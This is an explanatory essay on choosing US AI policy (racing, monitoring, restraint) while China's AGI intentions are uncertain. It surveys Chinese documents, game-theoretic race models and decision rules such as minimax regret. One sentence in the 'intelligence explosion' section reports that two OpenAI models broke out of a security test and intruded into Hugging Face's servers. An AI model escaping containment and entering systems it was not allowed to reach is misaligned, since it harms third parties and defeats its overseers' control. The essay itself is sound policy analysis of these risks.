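# Choosing US AI policy under uncertainty about whether China is pursuing AGI: robust decision making and real options

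## Choosing an AI policy without knowing what China is trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. No country had it at the end of 2026, but the leading American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to build it, and the US government had to decide how fast it wanted them to go. It had roughly three options. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and cutting back on safety work to do so. Monitoring means letting development run at its ordinary speed while spending money and attention to find out what others are doing. Restraint means deliberately developing or deploying AI more slowly than the country could.

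Which of these policies looks wise seems to depend on what China is trying to build. If China is racing to build AGI, an America that slows down may give its main rival a large military and economic advantage. If China is doing something else, rushing gains America little and leaves developers less time to find out whether their systems are safe. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; so America can't. Two of those three premises are about China, and Thompson adds that people who defend American strategy this way often begin by admitting they are not experts on the country.

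Beliefs about China's aim have already shaped policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, senior people in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. Officials who held all three beliefs had a strong reason to slow China down, and they chose to do it by targeting advanced chips.

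A rival's intent is what it is trying to build, and its capability is what it is able to build. A country may want AGI but lack the chips for it, or it may have the chips but use them to run factory robots.

The uncertainty about China's intent is also deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the odds or the model linking actions to results. An insurer faces ordinary risk because it does not know which houses will burn next year but can estimate the odds from decades of records. There are no past AGI races from which to estimate a frequency, and specialists who read the same Chinese documents come to opposite conclusions. Even if they agreed on a probability, the consequences would remain in dispute. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that he doubts a Chinese lead in superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans)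 would bring a "decisive strategic advantage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by Sheehan's account, thinks that losing AI to China would be decisive.

### The evidence in late 2026

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of China's behaviour. Its author, Jacob Stokes, concludes that the truth is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but that it is not the main goal for Chinese AI developers, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become so. Stokes also doubts that AGI would bring dominance by itself, since a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives.

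China's aims are hard to read partly because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, used the term in spring 2023, which excited some American readers. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early-2025 staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about Chinese racing, a *People's Daily* article a couple of months after the Politburo's use explained the term as the opposite of specialised AI, a much more modest idea than AGI. That reading has become harder to defend since March 2026, when China's 15th Five-Year Plan called for exploring pathways toward 通用人工智能 and listed general-purpose large models separately. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks the planners mean AGI this time. But the plan only says "explore",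 and its executive summary leaves AGI out. Qian calls the government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the best case that China is racing to build AGI, based on a series of official acts. The State Council's 2017 AI plan named general models and strong generalisation as research targets. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a way to win the global contest in technology. The Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted its own three-year plan. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI, and that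 August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan to put AI into every part of the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Party writers use similar language. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, wrote in the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for the country (Yu 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, "Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"). A research team from the same journal gave its survey of the industry a military title, *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues 2026). Chinese models have also improved. In September 2026, *The Wire China* described the release of two state-of-the-art models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, as a shock to those who had assumed that Chinese laboratories were not working at the frontier.

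There is documentary evidence that China is pursuing AGI, but much of it depends on interpretation. Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term AGI, and its conclusion about the AI+ plan rests on treating software agents and large models as "AGI-adjacent". A government that wanted only more productive factories could have issued most of the same documents.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue the opposite in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). They point out that China's leaders have never made AGI a national target, and that nobody has found signs of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. Most influential policy advisers in China think today's methods are promising but probably inadequate for AGI. The leadership wants AI for economic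 reasons, to move the country away from its low-cost export model.

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate also points to money and hardware. China's industry ministry opened a funding round that listed "AGI" alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed at data centres of 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Bank of China's trillion-yuan AI programce came to about $28 billion a year, spread over robotics, drones, new materials and other fields, compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American data-centre venture. Regulators also kept Baidu's chatbot from the general public for months while they finished their rules, which a government racing to build AGI would be unlikely to do.

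Chinese authors say similar things to Chinese readers. Yang Jianlei calls AI a tool of production, not a mind, and urges China to give up the Western habit of piling up computing power. The essay ran on the website of the Party journal Qiushi as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"). The scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, favors profitable applications over speculative breakthroughs.

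This case has two weak points. The spending figures date from early 2025, and they show what China did under American chip controls, which is poor evidence of what it would do without them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, on worldwide adoption of their free models and on building AI into cars, phones and robots, partly because of policy and partly out of necessity. American Affairs offers a more generous reading, in which China's stress on deployment is a sincere strategy rather than a fallback, and both readings may be true.

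Evidence about deployment divides people most sharply because it fits whether or not China is pursuing AGI, so more of it will not settle the question. Sceptics see the spread of AI through China's factories as a sign that the country is focused on manufacturing. But many Chinese scientists believe that general intelligence requires a body, so that a system can perceive the physical world, act on it and learn from what happens. On that theory, deploying robots is the way to reach AGI. Qian finds versions of this idea among company founders, academicians and state laboratories, and a professor who holds it, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo's April 2025 session. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's CSET, interprets that city's projects in the same way, with exposure to real-world tasks supporting a "march to general AI".

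### The "intelligence explosion" article and the laboratories

In mid-November 2026, Qiushi published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-driven improvement, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collected the reactions. Sheehan thought the article's language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, treats Qiushi as an early guide to changes in Party policy. Other readers took the article to be the journal's own opinion.

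Earlier statements suggest how much to rely on it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and intruded into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong (2026) then treated loss of control as a real danger in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the journal's website. Zhong concluded that countries should govern AI faster while continuing to develop it, and that American policy paid too little attention to safety. Xi had said that month that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary named after the remark, explains that development without speed would stagnate and without stability would be reckless. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers. Thorbecke (2026),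 in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, noted that the essay put social stability first and did not mention extinction.

So the November article went further than its predecessors in describing the danger, but not in proposing a remedy. It is probably some evidence of a belief that an intelligence explosion is possible, since people seldom warn against an event they think impossible. But a leadership that fears an intelligence explosion might either accept limits on AI or hurry to make sure that the explosion happens under its own control.

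Chinese laboratory leaders have begun to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the notion "a very plain idea". The work has started too. TMTPost's *中国人造出了那台"造AI的光刻机"吗？* ("Have the Chinese built the machine that makes AI?") reported in November 2026 on an agent that, without human involvement, rewrote core components of DeepSeek's software to run 9.8% faster. MiniMax, which has a purely commercial reputation, claimed in February that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code.

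Qian emphasizes that MiniMax did not describe this as self-improvement. Automating software work is profitable whatever a company believes about AGI, so firms can automate much of it without declaring AGI as a goal. Measuring Chinese ambition by how often speeches mention AGI will miss these firms.

### Leaders, firms and the speed of a change

The question "Is China racing?" combines separate questions about what the Party leadership wants, what the firms want, and how fast either could change course. The evidence is considerably better on some of these than on others.

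Most of the evidence about China's leadership suggests that it gives AI a very high priority and AGI a lower one. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi's government now cares about AI far more than any other technology, but values it as an aid to a great many industries. American observers ask whether each new result means AGI is close, but Sheehan thinks China's leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion.

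The firms are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, affirmed the goal of AGI to investors in May 2026, in remarks that later leaked. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Zhipu and Tsinghua University named their January 2026 meeting of the country's leading developers AGI-Next (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described himself to Thompson as an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously. He thinks the laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to the hard problems of safety. Some of the talk is surely salesmanship, since Zhipu's chief executive gave one much-quoted interview just before the company went public.

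How fast China's firms or its government could change course matters most for American policy, but there is the least evidence about it. The firms would hardly need to change, since they already build coding agents. For the state, ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, scattered over small and often underused clusters. Gathering existing chips under one programme should take less time than manufacturing new ones, though machines of different makes in different provinces do not combine easily, and China's total remains well short of America's. ChinaTalk suggests that a radical centralising of resources, together with a change of public tone, would mark a real shift. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, worries that a country that shifts late pays more to catch up and may take dangerous steps to do it. An American policy that relies on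 the Chinese leadership's present lack of urgency therefore depends on how long that would take to change, and nobody has a good estimate.

### Planning against capabilities

When defence planners are unsure of a rival's intentions, they traditionally set them aside and prepare for what the rival could do, with good reason. Only a few people know a state's intentions, leaders lie about them, and they can change within a week or when the leader does. Armoured divisions and shipyards, by contrast, take years to build, and satellites can count them. A state that prepares for a rival's capabilities is safe even if it has misjudged the rival's intentions.

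Daniel Remler applies much the same thinking to AI in a report summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). He wants American officials to judge Chinese models by the absolute dangers they pose instead of asking who is ahead in a race. This works well for models that already exist, because testers can obtain a Chinese model and find out whether it helps someone break into a power grid, whatever its makers intended.

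AGI does not exist yet, so there is nothing to test. The planner has to estimate what China could build in three or five years, which depends on how much money, electricity and talent its leaders decide to commit. The forecast therefore still requires a judgment about intent. American planners have gotten such a judgment wrong before. In the late 1950s they projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had lowered the estimate of missiles in place to a few dozen at most. Soviet leaders had chosen to build fewer than they could have.

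Assuming the worst about a rival is also riskier with AI than with tanks. Extra tanks cost money, but developing AI faster may itself cause the accident that everyone wants to avoid. Planners also can't count on a clear moment when the uncertainty ends, because AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, as CNAS points out. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by outside experts, raises the question of whether the greatest dangers might lie in this ambiguous period before AGI.

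The US government will thus have to choose an AI policy while China's intent is disputed and its future capability is a guess that depends on that intent. The government should keep trying to improve that guess, but it can also ask whether each policy would do acceptably well both if China is racing to build AGI and if it is not.

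## When the best American policy depends on whether China is racing

Racing makes sense for the United States if the benefit of reaching AGI first outweighs the danger that hurrying adds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a small mathematical model of this trade-off for RAND in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each of two countries chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which corresponds to racing. Both countries are still trying to build AGI at the baseline pace, and the model has no option for a pause or any other restraint.

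### RAND's payoffs

Exactly one country builds AGI first. It receives a payoff A, its total expected gain from developing and using the technology. The other country receives B from adopting AGI later. The first-mover advantage is A − B.

Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which lies between zero and one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected cost of the added danger. That danger includes an AI that escapes control, amateurs who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that ends in war. The United States can then expect the following:

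| | China baseline | China accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| US baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| US accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose China accelerates. The United States loses c whatever it does, so the danger drops out of the comparison. By accelerating too, it raises its chance of being first from x to one half, and gains

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If China stays at baseline, accelerating improves America's chance by the same amount but also creates a danger that would otherwise be absent, so the net gain is G − c.

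When G is larger than c, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race, and each ends up with the even chance it would have had if neither had raced, minus c. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if neither did. When c is larger than G, the United States should race if China races and hold to the baseline if China does. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and both countries prefer the one in which neither races.

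Martin and Kelly (November 2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the single-choice RAND model, mutual caution is rational only if c exceeds G and each side expects the other to be cautious.

Abraham and colleagues give no numbers. For illustration, let A be 100, B be 40, x be 0.3 and c be 20. G is then 0.2 × 60, or 12, which is less than c, so this is a coordination game. If China stays at baseline, the United States gets 70 by also staying at baseline and 62 by accelerating. If China accelerates, the United States gets 38 by staying at baseline and 50 by accelerating.

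Because c is an average over good and bad outcomes, it can be much smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad as being first is good, it would be a loss of 1,000. Racing would then have a c of 20 if it raised the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. Anyone who thinks racing adds more danger would use a larger c.

### How likely Chinese racing has to be

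Abraham and colleagues do not ask how confident the United States must be that China is accelerating before it should race, but the answer follows from their payoffs. Let q be the probability that China accelerates. The expected gain from racing is

qG + (1 − q)(G − c) = G − (1 − q)c,

and it is positive when q is greater than 1 − G/c. With the illustrative numbers the threshold is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. A president who puts the chance of Chinese acceleration at 30% should stay at baseline, and one who puts it at 50% should race.

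The threshold depends heavily on the first-mover advantage, which Bessent and Sheehan disagree about. If being first is decisive and A − B is 100 instead of 60, G rises to 20 and the threshold falls to zero. If AGI brings only a modest lead and A − B is 20, G is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. Two officials who read the evidence about China the same way could therefore favour opposite policies without either making a logical error. A separate RAND report offers a framework for this part of the dispute, using the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing, as opposed to a temporary head start.

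The same payoffs can be used to calculate the value of intelligence about China. At q = 0.4, the two American policies have the same average payoff of 57.2. If the United States could learn China's choice before making its own, it would get 70 in the 60% of cases where China stays at baseline and 50 in the rest, for an average of 62. Knowing China's choice is therefore worth 4.8 points, more than half of the 8 points the United States would lose by choosing the wrong policy when China is at baseline.

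Information is worth most at the threshold, where the two policies have equal expected value. At q = 0.1 it is worth only 1.2, because the United States would stay at baseline without it and would usually be right. If G exceeds c, it is worth nothing, because the United States would choose the same policy whatever it learned about China's pace. These values are upper limits because real intelligence arrives late and is sometimes wrong, and the calculation assumes that China does not change its choice in response to America's.

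All of this requires an estimate of q. When experts cannot agree on one, a government needs a decision rule that works without probabilities.

### If China is not trying to build AGI

Both countries in the RAND model want AGI and differ only in how fast they pursue it. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that China is not pursuing AGI at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns the United States against provoking a race that China does not yet appear determined to join.

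Adding this case is simple if one keeps RAND's assumption that somebody will build AGI. With no rival, the United States is certain to be first. It receives 100 at the baseline pace and 80 if it accelerates, since it still pays the 20 for the danger. The full set of American payoffs in the illustration is:

| | China not pursuing | China baseline | China accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| US baseline | 100 | 70 | 38 |
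| US accelerated | 80 | 62 | 50 |
| Gain from accelerating | −20 | −8 | +12 |

The new column makes racing harder to justify. If there is a 20% chance that China is not pursuing AGI, the probability that China is accelerating has to exceed 52%, instead of 40%, before racing is the better choice. If the chance that China is not pursuing AGI is above 37.5%, racing is never better, even if all the remaining probability is on China accelerating.

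The possibility that China is not pursuing AGI also changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose c is 10, so that G is larger and racing beats the baseline against both kinds of Chinese programme. Racing still loses 10 points if China is not pursuing AGI, because there is no race to win. The usual argument that America must race whatever China does therefore applies only if China is racing. When that is in doubt, information about Chinese intent has value again. In the original illustration, where c is 20, this information is worth as much as 7.5 to a government unsure whether China is "not pursuing" or "accelerated".

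One reasonable objection is that the model assigns no value to getting AGI sooner, so accelerating without a rival can only be a loss. Somebody who expects AGI to cure diseases would put a high value on having it two years earlier and add that benefit to the second row of the table. If the benefit exceeded 20 points, the United States should race in all three cases, for a reason unrelated to China.

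### When the choice repeats

Governments revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game played in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and choose again. This return is C for each country if both are at baseline and D for each if both are accelerating. If only one accelerates, it receives F and the slower country receives E. When AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the single-round game and the game ends.

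Suppose first that each country has to pick one pace and keep to it. Mutual baseline development is then stable if

[(1 − p)/p] × (G − c) < C − F.

The left side is the net gain from having accelerated alone when AGI arrives, weighted by the odds that it arrives. The right side is the interim income a country gives up by accelerating. Abraham and colleagues list a high p, meaning that AGI is unlikely in any one round, among the conditions that favour cooperation. That is right if baseline development earns more in the meantime. If accelerating earns more, a high p makes cooperation harder. In the illustration, G − c is −8. With p at 0.8, mutual baseline development holds as long as accelerating brings in less than 2 extra points a round. With p at 0.95, the limit falls to about 0.4, because the danger that deters racing is further away while the extra revenue comes immediately.

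Countries that can react to each other have more ways to cooperate. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and after that both accelerate for good. Cooperation holds if

[p/(1 − p)] × (C − D) + c > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

This threat can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose again that c = 10, with p = 0.8 and all interim returns at zero. In the single game, a country that accelerates alone gets 72 instead of 70, so it cheats. In the repeated game, it gets 72 only if AGI arrives in that same round, which happens one time in five. Otherwise its rival responds, and both end up with 60. Cheating is therefore worth 62.4 on average, well below the 70 from cooperating.

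Abraham and colleagues stress that the result depends on detection. A country that could hide its acceleration until AGI arrived would get the full 72, so the threat would not deter it. The threat also fails if both sides know which round will be the last. Each would cheat in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier round.

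### Sabotage as a third option

Philip Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is less hopeful about repeated play. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium of a single game is mutual sabotage. Root then adds, in turn, destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI whose goals differ from those of its makers) and the spread of dangerous systems to others.

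Repeated interaction can support cooperation in one RAND model but worsens competition in the other, so years of dealing with each other may not lead Washington and Beijing to cooperate. In both models, though, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

Even if Chinese leaders had no interest in building AGI, they might attack American data centres because they feared what America would do with it. In that case, the 100 points in the first column of the table would be too high, and American planners would need to know what China fears as well as what it is building. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would also help in Root's game, since sabotage is less tempting when it does little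 damage.

### If the two countries see the danger differently

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs about the payoffs, a limitation they acknowledge. This assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the United States thinks c is 20 and China thinks it is 10. China then believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates regardless of what it expects America to do. An American government that understands this should accelerate too and accept a payoff of 50, although it would have preferred the 70 from mutual caution. In this example, persuading Chinese leaders that the danger is twice what they think could be worth 20 points to the United States, far more than knowing their choice in advance.

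Even shared beliefs are not enough to prevent a race if neither side knows they are shared. If China privately puts c at 20 but thinks Americans put it at 10, it will expect America to race and will race in response. Statements like Qiushi's November article are therefore useful to American readers if they show how much danger China's leaders see.

### If AGI may never arrive

RAND's model also treats the arrival of AGI as certain. Doubt about whether AGI is possible does not by itself change the threshold, as long as the pace of development does not affect that possibility. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone can build AGI, the gain from racing and the danger both fall by half, so the threshold stays at 0.4. The threshold does rise if racing also brings losses that a country bears even when the project fails, such as money spent on data centres that turn out to be useless. If those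 losses are worth 3 points, the threshold is 0.55 when AGI is certain and 0.7 when the chance is one half. Doubt about AGI is therefore a reason for caution mainly when these losses are large.

Assuming that AGI is certain to arrive also rules out a world in which both countries stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, starts from that world, where neither side builds superintelligence and nothing happens. It compares this outcome with breaking a mutual pause, which leads a country either to victory or to losing control of its own AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, breaking the pause is worthwhile only when the chance of losing control is below 10%. Above that level, a mutual pause is stable, and the main difficulty is assuring each side that the other has really stopped. The 10% figure does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the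 race. That does matter in the RAND model, because countries at the baseline pace are still competing and one of them will come second.

### If the danger depends on who wins, or on how many race

In RAND's model, the damage from acceleration, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The best US reply to a racing China is therefore always to race, because holding back would not reduce the damage. That conclusion may not hold if a second country's acceleration adds to the damage.

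*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds on the RAND work but makes the danger depend on how careful the winner was. A cautious country that beats a reckless rival has therefore prevented a possible catastrophe. We can make the same change to the illustration by subtracting the 20-point penalty, c, only when the country that gets AGI first had accelerated. Racing against a racing China then gains the United States 6 points instead of 12. If c rises above 40, racing gains nothing, and the United States should stay at baseline in all three cases. No value of c could produce that result under RAND's rule.

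Roussel and colleagues also model a race in which one country is ahead. Each country chooses between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries no risk. In their base case, where the winner takes everything, two equal countries should each pause against a racing rival only if a catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one country's lead is large enough that it wins 88% of the time when both choose the same policy, it should pause against a racing rival once that ratio reaches about 1.4. The country behind keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses while the other country tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

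This weakens the claim that the US must always race if China does, at least when the US is ahead. However, the result depends on the generous assumption that a country that pauses can still win and is perfectly safe if it does. Roussel and colleagues also report that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. But one country always wins in their equations, so what they call uncertainty measures how much luck, rather than speed, decides the winner.

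The danger may also grow with the number of racers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources towards speed, and the probability of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar trap in the timing of deployment.

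The finding is about firms, not states, but it casts doubt on a fixed c. In the illustration, if a second racer adds more than 12 points of danger, racing is no longer the best reply to a China that is racing. With other numbers, the advice reverses. Suppose c is 10 when one country races and 25 when both do. The United States then gains 2 points by racing against a cautious China but loses 3 by racing against one that is also racing, so it should race only if China does not. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Abraham and colleagues mention chicken but consider it unrealistic under their own assumptions.

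*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race more gradually, with two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is to race. If it is moderate, there is also a "pacing" equilibrium, in which firms that are level wait for safety research to catch up, and if it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. The first two cases resemble RAND's two games, while the third has no counterpart in the RAND model under its standard assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

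They then suppose that a firm can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it harder to keep both sides pacing. How soon the United States would notice a Chinese acceleration may therefore matter as much to it as how likely it thinks one is.

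## Rules for choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

A threshold of 40% is little help to a president whose advisers put the chance of Chinese acceleration anywhere between 10% and 70%. In the mid-twentieth century, statisticians and economists developed several rules for this kind of problem that require only the payoffs. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, thought it generally reasonable to plan for the worst case when the probabilities do not exist or are unknown, according to the economist Charles Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

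According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that a government should reject any policy if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. That test seldom leaves only one policy, and the theorists disagree about how to choose among those that remain.

### A hedge as a third policy

So far the United States has had two policies to choose from. A third is a hedge, a measure that costs something now and limits the loss if a belief proves wrong. Here the United States would develop AI at the baseline pace while preparing to speed up, for example by securing sites and electricity for extra data centres and agreeing with companies how they would pool their chips.

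Suppose these preparations reduce the payoff by 3 points if the United States never uses them. If China accelerates, the United States follows a little late and gets 46 points, 8 more than at baseline and 4 fewer than if it had raced from the start. These payoffs are illustrative, and RAND's model does not include this policy.

The table gives each payoff with its regret in brackets. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

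| | China not pursuing | China baseline | China accelerated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US baseline | 100 (0) | 70 (0) | 38 (12) | 12 |
| US accelerated | 80 (20) | 62 (8) | 50 (0) | 20 |
| US hedge | 97 (3) | 67 (3) | 46 (4) | 4 |

The hedge is never the best policy, but it passes the theorists' test. It does better than the baseline if China accelerates and better than racing if China does not.

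### What the rules recommend

Under Wald's rule, the government chooses the policy whose worst payoff is highest. All three policies do worst when China accelerates, with payoffs of 38, 50 and 46. Racing has the payoff of 50, so under this rule the United States should race.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people instead choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the hedge. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that the two rules agree only in special cases, though people sometimes confuse them. If China accelerates, the United States is worse off whatever it does, but Savage's rule counts against a policy only the loss that another policy would have avoided. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

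Climate researchers use regret too. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) took 100 model structures from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The researchers averaged over uncertain quantities within each model and used regret only to handle uncertainty about which model was right. Similarly, in the running example, the 20-point penalty for acceleration is an average over possible accidents, but China's intent has no probabilities attached.

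Laplace's rule gives every future equal weight. The hedge then averages 70, the baseline 69.3 and racing 64. If unused preparations lowered the hedge's score by 4 points instead of 3, it would only tie with the baseline. Savage's rule is much less sensitive to this penalty, because the hedge wins as long as it stays less than 12 points behind the best policy in every future.

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize, published a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses. The decision-maker picks an optimism weight w between zero and one and scores each policy as

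w × (best payoff) + (1 − w) × (worst payoff).

The baseline scores 38 + 62w, racing 50 + 30w and the hedge 46 + 51w. Racing scores highest if w is below about 0.19, the baseline if w is above about 0.73, and the hedge in between. At w = 0 the rule is the same as Wald's. The rule uses only each policy's best and worst payoffs, so the payoffs when China is at baseline make no difference here.

Martin Starr's 1962 rule is to count the futures in which each policy does best and choose the policy with the highest count. The baseline does best in two of the three futures, racing in one and the hedge in none. A government that used this rule would stay at baseline and make no preparations, because losing by 3 points counts the same as losing by 20.

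Another rule is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting whatever is good enough. If good enough means a regret of at most 5 in every future, only the hedge qualifies. The limit is a matter of judgment. With a limit of 3, no policy would qualify, and with a limit of 12, the baseline would also qualify.

Each of the three policies is therefore the right choice under at least one reasonable rule. The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules by their logical properties in a RAND memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (1951). No rule has every desirable property, so an official who chooses a rule is also choosing which defect to accept. Some defects matter more than others in the case of China.

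### Assuming the worst about China

American officials often say that the country must plan for the possibility that China is racing. If they mean that it should choose the policy that does best in that case, they are applying Wald's rule to China's intent, and they would choose to race. In the illustration, racing scores 4 points more than the hedge if China is racing, 5 points less if China is at baseline, and 17 points less if China is not pursuing AGI.

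In a passage Manski quotes, Savage called Wald's rule "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that it can leave people acting as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they collect. Suppose American intelligence agencies established that the chance of Chinese acceleration was one in a thousand. An official following Wald's rule would still race, because acceleration would still be possible. Better intelligence could change the decision only by ruling acceleration out.

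Wald's rule is easier to defend in a zero-sum game, because a sensible opponent will try to bring about the worst case. But with the illustrative payoffs in the RAND model, if the US stays at baseline, China does better by staying there too than by accelerating, so it has no reason to choose the future that Americans fear most.

The rule's result can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the choice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of British planners deciding how much electricity-generating capacity to build. Under a worst-case rule, their answer could depend on the cost of pipes and boilers for hydrogen heating, which is the same whatever they build. Suppose an alliance would be worth 20 extra points to the United States if China accelerated, whichever policy America had chosen. The payoffs in that future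 would rise to 58 for the baseline, 70 for racing and 66 for the hedge. The worst payoffs across all futures would then be 58, 62 and 66 respectively, so Wald's rule would now select the hedge. The regrets would not change, because the alliance gives no policy an advantage over another.

An official could just as easily assume the worst about the technology and plan for the catastrophe behind the 20-point penalty instead of the average. That official would refuse to start a race against a China at baseline. The advice to "assume the worst" is therefore usable only once someone specifies what to assume the worst about, and American officials who apply it to China but not to accidents have already judged the danger from China to be more believable.

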